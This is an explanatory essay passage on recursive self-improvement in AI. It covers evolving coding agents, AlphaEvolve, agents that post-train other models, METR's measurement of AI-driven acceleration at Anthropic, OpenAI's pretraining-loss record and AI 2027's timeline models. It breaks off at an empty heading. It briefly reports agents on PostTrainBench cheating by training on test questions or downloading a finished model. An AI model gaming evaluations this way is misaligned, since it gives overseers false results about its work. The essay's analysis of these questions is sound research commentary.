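Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They began with a simple coding agent, a program that let Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet run commands and edit files. Each iteration has four steps:

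1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A second language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Two iterations ran at a time, so each took about eight hours. The average gain was 0.4 percentage points per iteration, but progress was uneven, since nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code. The useful discoveries were sensible software engineering, such as replacing a chosen piece of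 text instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

Two control runs show where the gain came from. In the first, the original agent made every change, so no improvement could help produce the next. This run still reached 39 per cent, although its gains tapered off quickly. About 19 of the 30 points gained by the full version therefore didn't need recursion. The other 11 may overstate the effect of recursion, because the full version cost more than twice as much to run. In the second control, the system had no archive and always modified its latest version, and it reached only 23 per cent.

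Jenny Zhang and colleagues then put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the first program and the best evolved one. The first program solved 19 per cent of the tasks, no more than with the old model, while the evolved program solved 59.5 per cent, almost ten points more than before. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the gains from evolution hardly carried over to other models. A program that had evolved there with an OpenAI model beat its starting version by only about one point when it ran on either Claude model.

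Later loops of this kind have also done much better on the tasks they practised on than on new ones. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI. In one, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score on 60 practice tasks from 51 to 93 per cent, but gained only 10 and 13 points on two other benchmarks. In another, a program scored 92.8 on its practice tasks but scored within a point of the original program on unfamiliar ones.

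### Speeding up training code

AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can score the answer. An engineer supplies a program and a scoring rule, and Google's Gemini models propose changes. The system runs and scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. One task can involve hundreds or thousands of proposals, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

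Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important kernel, a small routine for multiplying matrices, 23 per cent faster. This speedup accounts for the 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time, less than a day in a 90-day run. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. Thorstad describes this kind of bottleneck.

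The saving in engineers' time was larger, as AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. These gains do little to improve AlphaEvolve itself, however, because training Gemini 1 per cent faster doesn't make Gemini a better programmer.

Gains outside Google can be much larger. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the scientific software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast, both to train and to run. Google's own training code probably had less room for improvement because its engineers had already optimized it heavily.

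In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result improves (Karpathy, 2026). *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster, an average of about half a per cent per change.

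Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. But the agent was tuning a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so its discoveries didn't improve the agent itself. The training code was also only 630 lines long, though Karpathy expects every leading company to run such loops on its far larger code and calls doing so "just engineering".

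The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has a longer record of the same kind of work. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. AI agents shared the credit for four of them. METR's analyst judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but they looked much like recent human entries. Most of the speedup over the whole contest came from shallow and moderate changes, which made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper changes accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

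Some ideas from the contest have carried over to leading models. Moonshot, for example, adapted Muon, a training rule that began in the contest, for Kimi K2. Other ideas may help only small models. In July, METR (2026) cautioned that agents might solve many textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms used at the frontier.

### Models that train other models

In *PostTrainBench*, an AI agent gets a small pretrained model, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* reported that the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for versions that the models' developers had post-trained. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

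By November the gap was smaller, at least for one of the pretrained models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 4.5 to 36.5, compared with 44.8 for the official version. Sol's version beat the official one at calling software tools (93.5 against 84.0) but did much worse on open-ended requests (13.6 against 49.2), where a program cannot simply check the answer.

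The largest experiment of this kind ran in the autumn of 2026. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same pretrained Nvidia model, with about 30 billion weights, and six days to turn it into a good assistant. Each agent had 1,000 chip-hours and chose its own data and training methods. The researchers compared the resulting assistants with Nvidia's own, which was built from the same pretrained model and had its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

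All ten agents produced working assistants. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed 76 per cent of the gap between the pretrained model and Nvidia's assistant on the median benchmark. The other nine closed between 32 and 57 per cent. More computing didn't bring better results. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its assistant to two others that had taken about 1,000 chip-hours each. All the agents began by training their models on public collections of instructions and answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that they could carry out known methods well than that they could invent new ones.

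The agents then had three more days, and each received more than 200 comparisons in which people had judged its assistant against another. GPT-6 Astra went from closing 76 per cent of the gap to closing 87 per cent, mainly because its assistant got better at following precise instructions. The median change across the ten agents was only 2 points, and one assistant fell by 18 points. People's ratings improved more than the benchmark scores, partly because some agents had learned that people preferred longer answers.

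The agents' weights stayed the same throughout, and no newly trained model did the next round of work. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) comes closer to having a newly trained model do that work. One language model carries out tasks, judges the results and improves the working procedure, and training updates it from one generation to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that other AI models rated the later generations higher, but that scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

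In several systems that repeatedly retrain models, gains have shrunk or reversed within a few rounds. Chen and colleagues cite ECG-RSI, which revises its own training data and gained 13.1 points on outside benchmarks in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Another system did best after two rounds, and its score on finance questions then fell from 66 to 58. On a benchmark where agents search for better training data, 78 per cent of the searches that continued past their best result ended with a worse one.

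### Short and long loops

| Experiment | What the AI changes | One cycle | Gain | Later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Program around a fixed model | About 8 hours | 30 points in 80 cycles | Unknown after 80 cycles |
| AlphaEvolve | One kernel | Days for the whole search | 1% less training time | Unknown |
| autoresearch | Training code for a small model | About 5 minutes | 11% faster training from 700 cycles | Unknown |
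| RSI Arena (GPT-6 Astra) | Weights of a separate model | 6 days, then 3 | 76% of the gap, then 11 points more | Smaller |

A five-minute loop can run about 2,000 times in a week, an eight-hour loop 21 times, and a six-day loop once. The short loops are quick because each tests a small change, and they don't alter the model that does the research. Training can give a model knowledge and skills that no surrounding program could provide, but each attempt takes much longer to test.

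A company that runs short cycles during a training run can then put the new model into the improved program. One result suggests that this can work well: a program that evolved with an older model added 40 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench.

AI might also shorten the long loops, which matters because Ord showed that singular growth requires generation times to keep shrinking. Some of the delay in RSI Arena came from ordinary engineering problems. One agent's job waited almost 31 hours for chips. Another agent spent seven hours on memory errors before writing its own training program, which ran about seven times as fast as the standard one. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid most of the training. A model predicts how much each proposed change would help, and a small number of real training runs keep the predictions accurate.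 This saves time only if the predictions stay reliable for ideas unlike those already tested.

### Has the improver improved?

A rising score shows that a loop has made a better product, but the improver itself may be no better. To check the improver, Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers start from the same system with the same budget. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four ran such a test. In one of them, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In AIDE², another system, an improver discovered by AI and one designed by people finished at 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs each, too close to tell which was better.

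The MetaRSI result is evidence for one step of compounding, but an intelligence explosion would need many. Luck may also explain some of the reported results, since only 20 of the 90 studies ran the whole loop more than once and checked each result independently.

Even a well-designed loop is weak evidence of how fast a whole company's research would go. The experimenters choose the goal, the budget and usually the test, all of which a company has to work out for itself, and most of the models are small. The gains from separate loops may also add up to less when the loops are combined. In RSI Arena, the agents reserved so much memory for their own jobs that chips stood idle while other agents waited, until the organisers set a limit.

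### Why gains level off

Most self-improvement loops level off quickly, according to the review by Jiang Zhang and colleagues. For example, when a model only criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. The method itself may limit the gains, because a loop can run out of useful changes of the kind it can make, or its test can stop recognising real improvements. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment in which the share of answers approved by a model's own judge rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent.

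The other possible reason is that the fixed model inside the loop isn't good enough to find or use the next improvement. There is good evidence for this too. STOP, an early program that rewrites its own improvement procedure, got better at improving other programs when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5. On Qwen3-4B, the agent's average score in *PostTrainBench* rose from 27.5 with GPT-5.5 to 36.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If present models also lack the self-knowledge that Jiang Zhang and colleagues consider necessary, a slightly better model would not be enough for sustained improvement.

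In the first stage of RSI Arena, GPT-6 Astra submitted its final model after 43 hours and found nothing it preferred in the remaining four days. It made further progress once it had people's votes, although its own weights had not changed. This suggests that it had lacked useful feedback, but it also had more time and computing power, so the votes may not explain all of the progress.

If the fixed model is the limit, a plateau is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because RSI would replace the model in each generation. Progress could then be a series of rising plateaus, and its speed would depend on the size of each rise and the time needed to build the next model. If the method is the limit, a better model may plateau at the same level until someone finds a better test or a new kind of change. Researchers can check which is the limit by replacing the model and keeping the rest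 of the loop the same.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an attempt to raise the model's own limit. The method generates large numbers of post-training tasks and records how agents carry them out. Training on these records is meant to build post-training skill into a model's weights, so that the model could use it in the next loop.

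## Measurements of AI-assisted research inside AI companies

A company's records cover the whole feedback loop, from the first idea to the finished model, while experiments test only parts of it. Until November 2026, most published figures came from the companies and measured activity more than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated (2026) that coding agents must still have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him.

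In the summer of 2026, Tom's Hardware objected that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public. A company about to sell shares benefits from the impression that its product is improving ever faster. That November, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

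METR's work inside Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. It reported its results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

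Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, item response theory. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit the benchmark results. A model can therefore get a score even if it has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones.

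When progress accelerates, the line of scores on this index over time gets steeper. METR compared the line's slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Calculation | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

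Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, making almost two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year. But the 95 per cent interval makes this figure look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The same test results can show almost no acceleration or nearly a threefold one, depending on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks, which is the problem of scale that Chalmers conceded in 2010.

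METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, the other companies' scores are inflated, and including them may hide some real acceleration.

Most of the METR team concluded that the pace was about twice what it had been, based partly on non-public evidence. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. AP (2026) reported it more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR says the link between these scores and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

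### One jump or a faster pace

A single large improvement can look like acceleration. If one model is far above the trend and later models improve at the old rate, a line drawn through all the models will be too steep. Anthropic's Mythos models, a larger class than its Opus models, might have been such an improvement.

Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this explanation was plausible based on the public models alone. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which it dated by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, and these scores continued the steeper trend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier publications.

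The internal scores rule out a jump followed by the old pace, but not a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if progress after it is 1.63 times as fast as before. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained model, so they add less evidence than two separately trained models would.

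Brinsa notes that Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against that period.

Critics had questioned the choice of index before METR's assessment appeared. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long computer tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd preferred Anthropic's index for judging the feedback loop because coding skill is more useful for AI research. That is a good reason to watch it, but a company that trains its models heavily on coding will also improve fastest on an index that gives coding more weight.

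Epoch AI had also found that measures differed when it studied the earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration, but a single straight line best fitted the results on the fourth, WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of work. Neither analysis includes the internal scores that METR saw, but both show that progress can speed up in the skills that companies train for without speeding up everywhere.

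The tests are also becoming less useful. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated: the best models already get most questions right, so further gains barely show. METR's staff have the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

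### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

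Anthropic employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

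Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure of this size is about what a doubling of overall progress would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
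2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing doesn't speed up, research work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps about 10 times.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks because step 2 assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing, as Davidson and Houlden did when they set the elasticity of substitution at 1. If labour is a poorer substitute, a doubling would require even more of it, or be impossible with any amount. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but the calculation explains how employees can feel ten times as productive while the company improves its models only twice as fast.

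People still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence they covered.

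The most important redacted material for readers interested in an intelligence explosion is the evidence on bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters because Thorstad and others expect bottlenecks to stop the process. But the supporting analysis is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether METR examined the supply of chips for experiments, the length of training runs or something else. Even the complete data might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

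Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and he acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check.

METR was an unpaid outside assessor, which partly answers the complaint about commercial interest. However, it depended on data that Anthropic chose to provide, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

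### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

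In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

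METR had also read the private version of the August report, which was less firm. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but still considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined a lower number.

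METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it reviewed the February 2026 version of the same argument. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the company had overlooked the danger of a large speed-up in research before AI could do all of it. By November, that kind of speed-up was the main subject of METR's assessment.

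Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable, but other readings are possible, partly because the two baselines differ. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, while METR's is the rate over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch, progress could be 1.9 times METR's baseline and still well short of twice Anthropic's.

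### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He described modern AI as mainly the result of training a very good predictor of text, and argued that AI companies should compare their progress at predicting text. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

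The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "chocolate". Averaging over every token in a large body of text gives the model's loss:

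loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The first three losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into a typical probability, using a geometric average.

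| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

A model makes such a prediction for every token, so small gains in probability multiply. For a passage of 100 tokens, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the probability the model assigns to the actual text more than three million times as high.

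Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. They note that standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

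This is valuable evidence because it comes from a different company and doesn't depend on benchmarks that developers can train for. Loss is also more precise than most test scores. But a sevenfold change in loss isn't comparable to a twofold change on a capability index, because nobody has shown that equal changes in loss produce equal changes in what a model can do.

The old rate is also a poor baseline because OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and o3, when most of the company's gains evidently came from later stages of training. Some of the steep fall in 2026 may therefore come from the company returning to pretraining.

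Raschka wants the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs. The choice of training data also affects the result, because a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving as much at other text. The acceleration could therefore be real and still have several explanations besides AI doing the research. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so he apparently did not see one in the record so far.

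### Algorithms and training compute

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his own company's loss curve. He praised loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was less enthusiastic about Pachocki's proposal that each company commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models better. According to oaoage's summary of his objections, a company could shift its loss by changing its training recipe or the test format, and a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

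Kaplan also supplied some of the missing information on compute, for Anthropic's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. He attributes most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to better algorithms.

The largest training run known in 2024 was already roughly that size, so Anthropic seems to have built some of the best models of 2026 without much larger runs. This is evidence against the idea that better algorithms help only when training runs keep growing. It also fits METR's finding that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration, although both conclusions rely on Anthropic's data.

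Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a company can use far more compute on experiments than on the final training run. On his account, the size of the training run is less likely to limit the feedback loop, but the number of experiments a company can run remains a serious bottleneck.

Companies may soon publish more directly relevant figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

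### What the data show about the feedback loop

Both datasets show faster progress, but neither establishes that the pace keeps rising. Anthropic's pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there, or it could have risen steadily over the year from 1.4 to 2.4 times. A straight line through the year's scores would look much the same in both cases. The following year would again bring 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace in the first case, but 2.9 in the second if the rise continued, and 3.9 the year after that. An intelligence explosion needs the second kind of acceleration, and a year of scores from a few models is too little data to tell the two apart.

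Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the capability index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in efficiency. Doubling the line's slope makes that exponential growth faster. Cotra's projection that superintelligence could arrive within a year also assumes that the acceleration compounds.

Neither record includes the generation time. A company can double its pace by halving the generation time, or by keeping it the same and getting twice as many points from each cycle. Under Ord's theorem, only a shrinking generation time can lead to singular growth. METR's use of internal availability dates helps, because a model can start assisting with research on that day. But the dates don't show when work on each model began or which earlier model contributed most to it, and neither do the intervals between releases.

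Tom Davidson, who built several of Forethought's models, thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for early automation of AI research more than the case for an explosion afterwards (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He writes that better models have added much more research labour than he expected, and that this labour has sped up progress even though compute growth has not accelerated. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the compute bottleneck. Some of the progress also came more easily than expected, for example through reinforcement learning. He still thinks a chip shortage could slow the self-improvement loop later, and that the evidence "could go either way".

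In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, written after METR's report, O'Shei (2026) puts more weight on that shortage of compute, because faster researchers increase the demand for hardware. Davidson's answer is sound, since progress doubled despite this demand, but it doesn't show that a second doubling would be as easy. The easiest way to shorten the wait for chips is to choose experiments better, and there is a limit to how much that can help.

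METR's results also count against Naam's September conclusion that the loop was far too weak to sustain itself. They don't refute it, because a loop can double the pace of progress once and still be too weak to keep raising it. Anthropic's staff surveys allow a rough check of the loop's strength. Engineers estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold in the survey published in April, and staff estimated theirs at about twelvefold in October. The index on METR's chart was rising by about 29 points a year, or 14 to 15 points in those six months, so a tripling means the reported gain grew by about 8 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated 9 per cent from earlier models and put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15 per cent.

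On these figures, AI added far more to research in October than in April, but each point of capability added no more than it had in April. The surveys had different respondents and different questions, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's. The comparison could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would be enough to put the loop above the threshold.

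## Extrapolating AI capability trends

Forecasters can also extend past trends in AI performance instead of using growth equations. They usually use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so an AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at about 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth had been about twice as fast since 2024.

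To extend the chart, a forecaster must choose a curve. Some curves, like the hyperbolas fitted to world population, reach infinity on a date that depends mostly on that choice.

### AI 2027 and the 10 per cent rule

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. One of the models behind it extrapolated the time-horizon trend to the point where AI becomes a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The model gave a 45 per cent weight to a super-exponential curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

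If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones take 3.6 months, 3.2 months, 2.9 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4/0.1 = 40 months

The horizon, H, starts at H₀ and after t months is:

H = H₀ / (1 − t/40)^6.6

This is the singular case of the standard growth equation, with an exponent of about 1.15. The model's central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the horizon would become infinite after 45 months. Like the model, the table starts from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

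| Month | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 49 minutes | 2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| 36 | 8.8 hours | 128 hours | about 470 working years |
| 40 | 13 hours | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, noisy data could hardly separate the two faster curves. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

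### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent, not on the starting horizon or the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

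If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months when each doubling takes 15 per cent less time than the one before, and after 90 months when each takes 5 per cent less. titotal found no good reason for choosing 10 per cent, and the simulations included no uncertainty in that figure.

In the critique's best test, titotal fitted two super-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points. The curves fitted almost equally well, so the data were not enough to choose between them. One curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4 per cent less time than the last, gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

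titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI had made research slower than it would have been without any AI, which makes no sense. In December 2025 the forecasters published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, where they traced this result to a bug. One of them had estimated that AI was speeding up research 1.1-fold in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up 8.5-fold. Halfway between, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the forecast nine months later. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic had prompted, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

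The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but they still defended super-exponential growth and thought they should have given it a probability above 45 per cent. Their main argument was that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures tasks by human working time. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve has to reach infinity somewhere. They also argued that long tasks depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks might then take less progress than going from one minute to two.

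The argument from human working time is sound, but it doesn't show that the curve has already begun to bend, or how sharply. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without knowing what his answers would imply. His estimates suggested that the 10 per cent rule is too aggressive at short horizons. The argument from planning is weaker. A reader of Todd's essay on acceleration objected that a junior programmer who can handle several weeks' work isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project for years.

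The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to nanoseconds should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings are slower at an earlier point on the same curve. This is consistent, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite then depends on the current doubling time, which is hard to measure, and on a percentage that nobody has measured.

### Forecasts that moved by years

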